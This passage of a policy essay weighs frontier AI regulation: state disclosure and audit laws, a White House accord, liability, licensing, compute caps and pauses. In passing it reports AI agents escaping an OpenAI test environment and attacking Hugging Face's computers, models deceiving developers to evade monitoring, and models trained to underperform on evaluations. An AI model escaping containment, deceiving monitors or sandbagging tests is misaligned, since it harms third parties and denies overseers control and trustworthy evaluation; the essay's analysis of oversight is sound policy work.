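A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers little more than the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the Act lists no safety grounds for rejecting it, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

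The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* lists outside audits among the bill's requirements. Neither provision is in the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. Under the final Act, a developer may release a model it considers dangerous if its own framework allows the release and it reports its assessment honestly.

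Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sensibly protects the auditor's independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor's staff read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

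The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their procedures work as intended. That is a real gain, because someone now checks whether a company takes the precautions it describes. But the auditor checks for compliance with the Act, which mainly means publishing a framework and following it. The Act sets no minimum safety standard for the framework, so a developer with lax standards could pass the audit every year, much as companies in England's Responsibility Deal could keep pledges that required little of them.

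The reporting duty is also narrow. In both states, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model and nobody had yet been hurt, these provisions would not require the developer to tell the state. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring does count, even if nobody is hurt, provided it does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

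The state laws may still influence developers far outside those states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that California, New York and Illinois have effectively created a national standard, and notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. It is too early to say whether the New York and Illinois laws reduce risk, because their duties do not begin until 2027 and 2028.

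### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord of 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the findings.

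The accord's auditor is meant to check whether the controls and detection methods work, so on paper its task is more directly related to the danger than the auditor's task in Illinois. But the accord creates no penalties, names no auditors and puts no federal agency in charge. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the matter of the external auditor had still not been settled at a later meeting between administration officials and the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027.

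The accord restricts developers less than the Illinois law does, since a company can abandon it without breaking any rule. How much it reduces risk depends on what the auditors test and how the directors respond to unfavorable findings. If a company delayed a profitable model because of an auditor's finding, that would be some evidence that the arrangement worked.

### What experts expected of these measures

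*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on which measures would reduce those risks. Researchers at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, led the work. They invited 303 people and received 76 responses. Respondents rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; discrimination; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, together with other serious threats to public health and safety.

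The next table shows the share of experts who agreed that a measure would effectively reduce risk. The range runs from the risk area with the least agreement to the one with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
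| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Red lines that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents also included outside audits in their preferred combination of ten measures. The order of the measures doesn't follow their intrusiveness. More experts expected incident reporting to be effective than halting a developer's work, although reporting restricts the developer much less. Some may have doubted that anyone could draw the red lines correctly. Agreement that a measure works also doesn't show how large its effect would be. Experts who thought audits would cut the risk by 5% and by 50% could both have ticked "agree".

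Only 7.9% of the survey's respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, while about 80% came from universities and non-profit organisations. Those who replied may have been more worried about AI than those who didn't. The survey also predates the 2026 models. Respondents were thinking of systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and might judge the same precautions differently for agents that can work unsupervised for many hours.

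The figures also don't apply directly to the new state laws. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law already required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. The audit they described was an outside judgement of a model's safety before release, whereas the Illinois audit is a yearly check on a company's compliance. Their version of incident reporting included near misses, which several experts considered important, but the state laws exclude most near misses. The survey therefore supports stronger forms of auditing and incident reporting than either state has adopted.

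None of the 27 measures was liability or insurance, so the survey offers no help in comparing them with audits.

### Liability and insurance

A developer that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it would avoid. This appeals to governments partly because they don't have to know which precautions are best. The developer usually knows more about its models than any official, and liability gives it a motive to use that knowledge.

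New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws give the public no new right to sue over violations, but they leave existing legal remedies in place. In an ordinary negligence case, a victim would have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. That could be difficult if a criminal used the model to plan an attack, since the developer would blame the criminal. A published safety framework might help the victim by recording what precautions the developer had promised. But both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a victim might have to go to court to see them.

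The more basic problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Write *p* for the chance of a catastrophe, *H* for the harm it would do and *A* for the developer's assets. Then:

> The developer's expected payment is *p* × min(*H*, *A*), while the expected harm to everyone is *p* × *H*.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $2 billion would reduce the chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall by $10 billion, but the damages the developer could expect to pay would fall by only $0.5 billion, because it can't pay more than it has. A developer that cared only about money would therefore not buy the precaution. Raising the damages would make no difference, because the developer would already lose everything. After the worst catastrophes, there might also be no functioning court in which to sue.

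Liability is therefore better suited to harms a developer could pay for without going bankrupt, such as fraud or a limited cyberattack. It may reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly if the precautions against these harms also help prevent catastrophe. Some lawyers have proposed extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still can. Courts would then have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, which is likely to be very contentious.

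Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk in advance. An insurer might do some of a regulator's work by charging a careless developer more or requiring an independent test before covering a model. But insurers set prices from past losses, and a catastrophe that has never happened provides no such data. Insurers also have limited funds, so a policy might cover $1 billion of a $2 trillion loss and give the developer no added incentive to prevent the rest. The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But the law caps the total they owe, so the public bears any loss beyond the cap unless Congress finds another way to pay.

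As with taxes and licences, how intrusive an insurance requirement is depends on its terms. A large developer could probably buy $1 billion of cover and carry on much as before, but no insurer could provide $2 trillion, so requiring that much would in effect ban the model.

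## Licensing, compute caps and a pause

Under licensing, a regulator, rather than the developer, decides case by case whether a model may be trained or released. A compute cap replaces these individual judgements with a numerical limit on computing power, and a pause stops all work beyond a stated level until someone lifts it. These measures work only if officials can tell which models a rule covers and whether anyone has broken it.

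### A licence to train or release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They expected self-regulation to fall short, because models can develop dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and copies can spread quickly. Governments would therefore need safety standards, a register of who is building what, and a way to make companies comply. An authority could punish companies that broke the standards, or license the release of frontier models and possibly their development.

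Whether the licence covers development matters a great deal. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI would not have needed a release licence for that model. A licence to train would have covered it, but the regulator would have had to decide before the model existed, based on little more than the developer's plans.

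The rule has to apply to models before anyone knows what they can do. Anderljung and colleagues therefore included any general model that could prove dangerous, and suggested starting with those that take a very large amount of compute to train. They left specialised models, such as one that designs toxic molecules, to more targeted laws. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

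Supporters often compare AI licensing with drug approval. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people. It then usually runs three phases of trials, and cannot sell the drug until the agency accepts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Supporters of AI licensing most want to copy the requirement that the company prove its case.

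The comparison with drug approval is weaker in other respects. An approved drug remains the same substance, and its trials show how often it harms patients with a particular disease. A developer can retrain an approved model, or a customer can connect it to new software, and it may then do things the regulator never tested. Nobody can run a trial to see how often a model causes a catastrophe. The FDA's standard review also takes about ten months, by which time a frontier model may be close to obsolete.

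A regulator could rely on estimates of risk instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the government forbid anything above a limit, such as 1% a month. The group concedes that this is enormously high. American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 40%. The AI Futures Project calls that an improvement because its example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. A regulator with a much lower estimate would have no reason to accept such a limit.

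Licensing could also create false confidence. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and the regulator's tests catch seven of them. If every safe model passes, the regulator licenses 93 models, three of them dangerous. That is a large improvement, but only if people don't take the licence as proof of safety. Companies may also learn to satisfy the regulator on paper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one for its own use.

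Another worry is regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Several contributors to the 2023 proposal worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Critics gained another argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas the debate about AI is public and voters distrust the industry. His answer is fairly persuasive about how a law gets passed, but less reassuring about the following ten years, when public attention may fade and the regulator will need to recruit people who understand frontier models,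 most of whom work for the companies it supervises.

### Powers that fall short of a licence

The European Union's AI Act gives officials strong powers without requiring a licence. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in New York.

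But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so officials may discover a danger only after the public has access. A recall works if the model runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot retrieve published weights that thousands of people have copied.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a similar arrangement for the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test every frontier model, and the government could block a release, a training run or a model's use inside the company if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports this power but expects many disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

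Such a power is a veto, which allows a company to proceed unless the regulator objects, whereas a licence requires it to wait for the regulator's approval. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. If companies finish 20 models a year and the regulator can examine only five, the other 15 can go ahead under a veto but must wait under a licence.

Governments can sometimes stop a release with laws they already have. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced the company to disable that model and Mythos. Export law was not designed for this and gave the company no published safety standard to meet.

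### Setting and checking a compute cap

With a compute cap, officials only have to count. They can estimate training compute from a model's design, as roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Officials who don't trust the developer's figures can work from the hardware:

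> Training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of training.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training uses 40% of that speed, reaching three possible caps would take about this long:

| H100 chips | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
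| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 1 month |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that building superintelligence soon would probably lead to human extinction, has published a detailed design for a global cap. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ operations. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in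 total in 2025, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility.

The ceiling is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of New York's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so people could keep using it and similar existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

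*How to Catch a GPU* divides the work of enforcing such an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop banned training in the facilities they monitor, track newly made chips into those facilities, and find the chips that already exist. The paper covers only technical feasibility and specialised AI chips, not politics, cost or consumer graphics cards.

Monitored facilities are the easiest to check. Inspectors could combine cameras with measurements of power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power to the whole building. New chips also seem feasible to track, since only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and the factories are few enough for a coalition to halt production if tracking failed.

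Finding existing chips is much harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that 20.2 million frontier AI chips existed worldwide, and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. But the large data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for big facilities and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

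Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. As the table above shows, a facility of that size could break MIRI's 10²⁴ cap in three days, and one with 1,000 chips could do so in a month. Satellites alone therefore could not enforce the cap. Inspectors would also need sales records, informants and the right to search suspicious buildings at short notice. A cap of 10²⁶ would be far easier to police, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would have to run for eight years to break it.

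Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A million hidden chips could train the same model whether they made up half the world's supply or a hundredth of it.

### How a fixed cap erodes

A fixed cap loosens as training methods improve. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of *g* each year, a cap of *C* operations will, after *t* years, allow the ability that takes *C* × *g*ᵗ operations today. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of threefold a year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimates include a faster rate of about sixfold a year.

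| Years after the cap begins | Growth in effective compute at 3× a year | Growth in effective compute at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 6× |
| 2 | 9× | 36× |
| 3 | 27× | 216× |
| 5 | 243× | 7,776× |

To keep the permitted capability constant, officials would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years at the slower rate, or 2.8 × 10²² at the faster one. But each cut brings smaller clusters of chips within the rule, and these are harder to find. After two years at the faster rate, someone with 16 H100s could match what a 10²⁴ run achieves today in about 50 days of training. That would still be illegal without approval, but under the draft agreement nobody would be monitoring those chips. Officials would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips as well, and might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think that might be impossible,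 and that it would be wrong even if it worked.

Progress isn't always this smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of progress at the slower rate, and regulators might have little warning of another such jump.

Developers can also move computation away from the training stage that is most obviously capped. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. The models that need the most compute are therefore not always the most capable, and a cap just below GPT-4.5's total could have blocked that model but allowed its more capable successor. Caps can still be useful, since a strict enough one would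 have blocked both.

To slow the erosion, MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of secret research.

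A compute cap mostly restricts firms that own thousands of chips, whereas the research ban could restrict a graduate student with a notebook. Banning research therefore needs a much stronger justification than capping compute, even though both measures might be on rung 7.

### What a pause would stop

Halting the release of new models keeps them from the public, but developers can still train them and use them internally. Halting training stops developers from building more capable models but leaves existing ones on sale. A halt to release may be enough to keep criminals from misusing new models, provided nobody steals the weights. But a developer's own staff may be the first to lose control of a model, so a halt meant to prevent that would have to cover training or internal use.

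A government could enforce a temporary halt to training by controlling what companies do with their chips. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use all their compute to run existing models (inference) for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money and have no chips left for training. A milder version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures.

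Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a research group, describes a way to enforce the pause through hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Older chips would gradually go out of service. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. The main weakness is the transition, because millions of chips that can train models already exist and somebody would have to track them until they wore out.

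Amodei proposes a waiting period rather than a full halt. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later models. This targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Lifland modelled the effect, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. In his model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay one training run by six weeks. Lifland expects this to hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but the comparison suggests that a pause in the largest training runs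 may achieve little if smaller experiments continue.

### Deciding what is banned

The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* criticizes "pacing", the usual term for slowing AI development, as vague enough to cover many different policies. A law would have to be more exact, but the obvious distinctions are hard to draw.

One difficulty in halting AI training is distinguishing it from running a model. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt thousands of tasks and rewarding the successes, so much of the computation in training goes to running the model. During a halt, a company could collect such attempts from its ordinary service and train on them later, or pay another firm to produce them. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and would rely on auditors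 and whistleblowers to catch violations. It concedes that companies could still stockpile data before the halt, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

Safety research is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies reserve compute for safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute to gain an advantage would be paying for research that its rivals could read. However, companies may keep their best methods out of these experiments, which would make the results less relevant to real models. The group would start by reserving about 5% of compute and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

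A law could avoid these distinctions by limiting what a model can do. According to UA.News, Amodei prefers this to limiting compute, and would ban models that pass a given level of ability without matching safeguards. OpenAI's leaders responded on the same day with a similar scheme, in which a company must show that it can control the risks of one level before moving to the next. They would measure ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. The scheme also leaves out the government's role and the consequences for a company that broke the rules.

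Capability limits target the danger more directly than compute limits do, but they have the same problems as licensing, because someone has to test each model and a company might train one to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could expose this by giving the model extra training on the tested skills and seeing whether its score jumped. In his reply to Amodei, Lifland favours limits on the compute that companies use for AI research, at least for now. He has a good case where trust is low, because an auditor can count chips without deciding how dangerous a model is.

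### Who would have to stop

When one company pauses, outsiders have no good way to confirm it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for the training run it delayed, or could see when the run began. Inspectors inside the company could confirm a pause, but competitors would still be free to continue.

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law. Holland & Knight explains that American courts could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on these grounds. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver. The accord says the companies will meet regularly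 to set safety standards, which might serve the same purpose, though a court may disagree.

A national pause would solve the antitrust problem but leave other countries out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That assumes Chinese companies would keep their current pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, argues that they depend heavily on following American work, for example by training on the output of American models. It puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow so closely. On this view, limits on American compute would shrink the lead without necessarily ending it, and longer delays before release might not shrink it at all. A complete halt is a harder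 case because any lead would eventually run out.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, aims for a verified halt in every country, which could last for decades. The halt would end once researchers had a many-year record of solving alignment problems and governments had strong controls on misuse. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could take stronger action to disrupt a project to build superintelligence. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is less demanding. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, it would have the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years.

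People at the leading companies now partly support these proposals. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from an option to slow or pause AI development, but only if companies in several countries stopped together under rules that everyone could check. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports that the company thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

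On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The statement did not call for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the means to slow down, but it only weakly suggests that they want to use them.

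Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for independent evaluators inside each company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. But he said that pacing did not mean halting training, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed that companies could build it safely.

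Only the first of those reasons depends on other countries. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone. If he would, the dispute is mostly about verification and diplomacy; if not, it is about how dangerous the technology is and how much people would lose by waiting. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on both counts. He thinks many years of slower development are necessary, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious about a deal. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

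The US government has refused to slow down. Homeland Security Newswire reports in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal for fear of losing ground to China. The Chinese response was also hostile. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Later that month the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from an inspection regime.

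The congressional elections in November 2026 made American legislation more likely. In 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin expects an AI bill to have a reasonable chance of getting the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. But Trump opposes any binding AI regulation and could veto the bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats will have at least 250 and 56. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override could need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks that many could support more modest measures, such as protection for whistleblowers or a requirement to secure model weights against theft before training more powerful models.

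## Ranking by restriction and ranking by risk

Even a mild measure can be dangerous, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics argued with the example of "Bike ed", an Australian cycling course that it said had increased injuries. The effects were worst for younger children, those whose parents had less education, and those with no other cyclists in the family. A policy near the bottom of the ladder therefore seems to have done the most harm to children who were already more likely to get hurt.

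The evidence is weaker than the Council's wording suggests. It comes from *School based bicycle safety education and bicycle injuries in children* (Carlin, Taylor and Nolan, 1998), which compared 148 children treated in Melbourne hospitals for cycling injuries with 130 other young cyclists from the same area. Of the injured children, 36% had taken the course, compared with 25% of the others. The odds of injury were 1.64 times as high for children who had taken it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 2.75, so chance could explain the result. For boys the estimate was 2.0, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.8. *Prevention of bicycle-related injuries in children and youth* (Richmond, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) later reviewed 25 studies of cycle training and found no significant effect on injuries overall. The course probably did not protect children, and it may have harmed some.

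AI safety research could have a similar effect. Binder (2021) points out in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity. Safer techniques could lead such an actor to launch a system it would otherwise have held back, so spreading those techniques may not always reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential).

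How much a policy restricts people is a separate matter from its residual risk, the chance of catastrophe that remains once the policy is in force, including any risk the policy creates. As in the threshold rule, *I*(*m*) is the intrusiveness of a measure *m*. Write *R*(*m*) for its residual risk and *L* for the highest residual risk a government will accept, which is another way to express the effectiveness threshold. There are then two things a government might look for:

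> The least intrusive option that works: minimise *I*(*m*), subject to *R*(*m*) ≤ *L*.
>
> The least risky option: minimise *R*(*m*).

Even if every step up the ladder made people safer, a government looking for the least intrusive option would stop at the lowest rung that was safe enough, while one looking for the least risky option would go to the top. If some strict measures also create danger, the least risky option may be in the middle of the ladder, and the top rung may not be safe enough.

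### How strict AI measures might add risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He calls them plausible but does not estimate how likely each is. Some would raise the risk from AI itself, for instance by shifting development to less careful people or by causing a sudden jump when the pause ends. Others would raise different risks by concentrating power or delaying AI's help against pandemics.

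Winter and Bullock also worry about less careful developers, and argue that overly strict rules could push AI development to places with less oversight. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this could happen. A leading country restrains its companies while a rival six months behind continues at full speed, with safety research that is half as productive. Two of the rules he tests, a monthly limit on risk and a requirement to use older models for AI research, make a catastrophe less likely in the leading country but more likely in the world as a whole. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when the rival can catch up and have very capable models too.

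One reply is that the rival depends on the leader's discoveries. In Gan's model, the rival is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Gan derives the 81% from his other assumptions rather than from measurement. A stronger reply is that both countries could stop, provided each can detect cheating by the other. A leading company could also pause by itself for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

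A pause could lead to a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, because chips and methods may keep improving in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. On these assumptions, a developer would have 16 times as much compute after a two-year pause and could improve its models four times as fast as when it stopped. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

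The government could prevent much of this jump by keeping some controls after the pause. In Gan's model, a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, which frees the rest for safety research or customers. So the jump happens only if the government lets developers put most of their accumulated compute into making models more capable. The government might well allow this, because companies that have waited two years will press hard to make up for lost time.

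A pause on training leaves existing models in use. Gan separates the danger of moving to a stronger model, which a pause stops, from the danger of operating the current one, which continues every month. Safety research reduces both. In the scenario he uses in both papers, a year of this research at the usual rate cuts the danger at any given level of ability to about 36% of what it was. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and if the effect is small, a long pause achieves much less than in his scenario.

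Strict measures can concentrate power because somebody has to enforce them. If a government exempts its own security services, the most capable models may move into secret military programmes. Bostrom fears that this would weaken democratic oversight and make a coup easier. He also fears that a worldwide enforcement system might eventually become totalitarian.

But a race without rules could also concentrate power, since the first company or state to build superintelligence might dominate everyone else. The details of enforcement matter too. Counting chips in large data centres requires little power over ordinary people, while monitoring home computers requires a lot. A law can also include an expiry date and independent courts. Bostrom accepts that an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid the move into military programmes, but he thinks such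 a ban would be more likely to become permanent. This worry seems much stronger for a decades-long global ban than for a licensing system.

The last of these worries is that a pause would delay advanced AI that might help to stop a pandemic or prevent a war. How serious this is depends on how large those other dangers are. Suppose they add up to a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year and advanced AI would remove them completely. A ten-year pause would then add about one percentage point of risk, which would be worth accepting if the pause lowered the risk from AI by more than that. A pause on frontier models also need not cover specialised systems that design vaccines, and it might reduce the danger of pandemics if more capable models would have helped someone engineer a virus.

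### Extinction, ordinary deaths and economic growth

Bostrom argues against a long delay mainly by counting ordinary deaths as well as extinction. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be about 33%.

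He then considers the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the chance of catastrophe at launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months under his formula, which uses a death rate of 2.5% a year before superintelligence.

The answer is very different if only extinction counts. If we keep the same 20% and the same rate of improvement, but replace ordinary deaths with the 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, which again ends once superintelligence arrives, the delay that gives humanity the best chance of survival is about 29 years. These calculations are crude, but they show that a pause can look reckless or prudent depending on which harms one includes.

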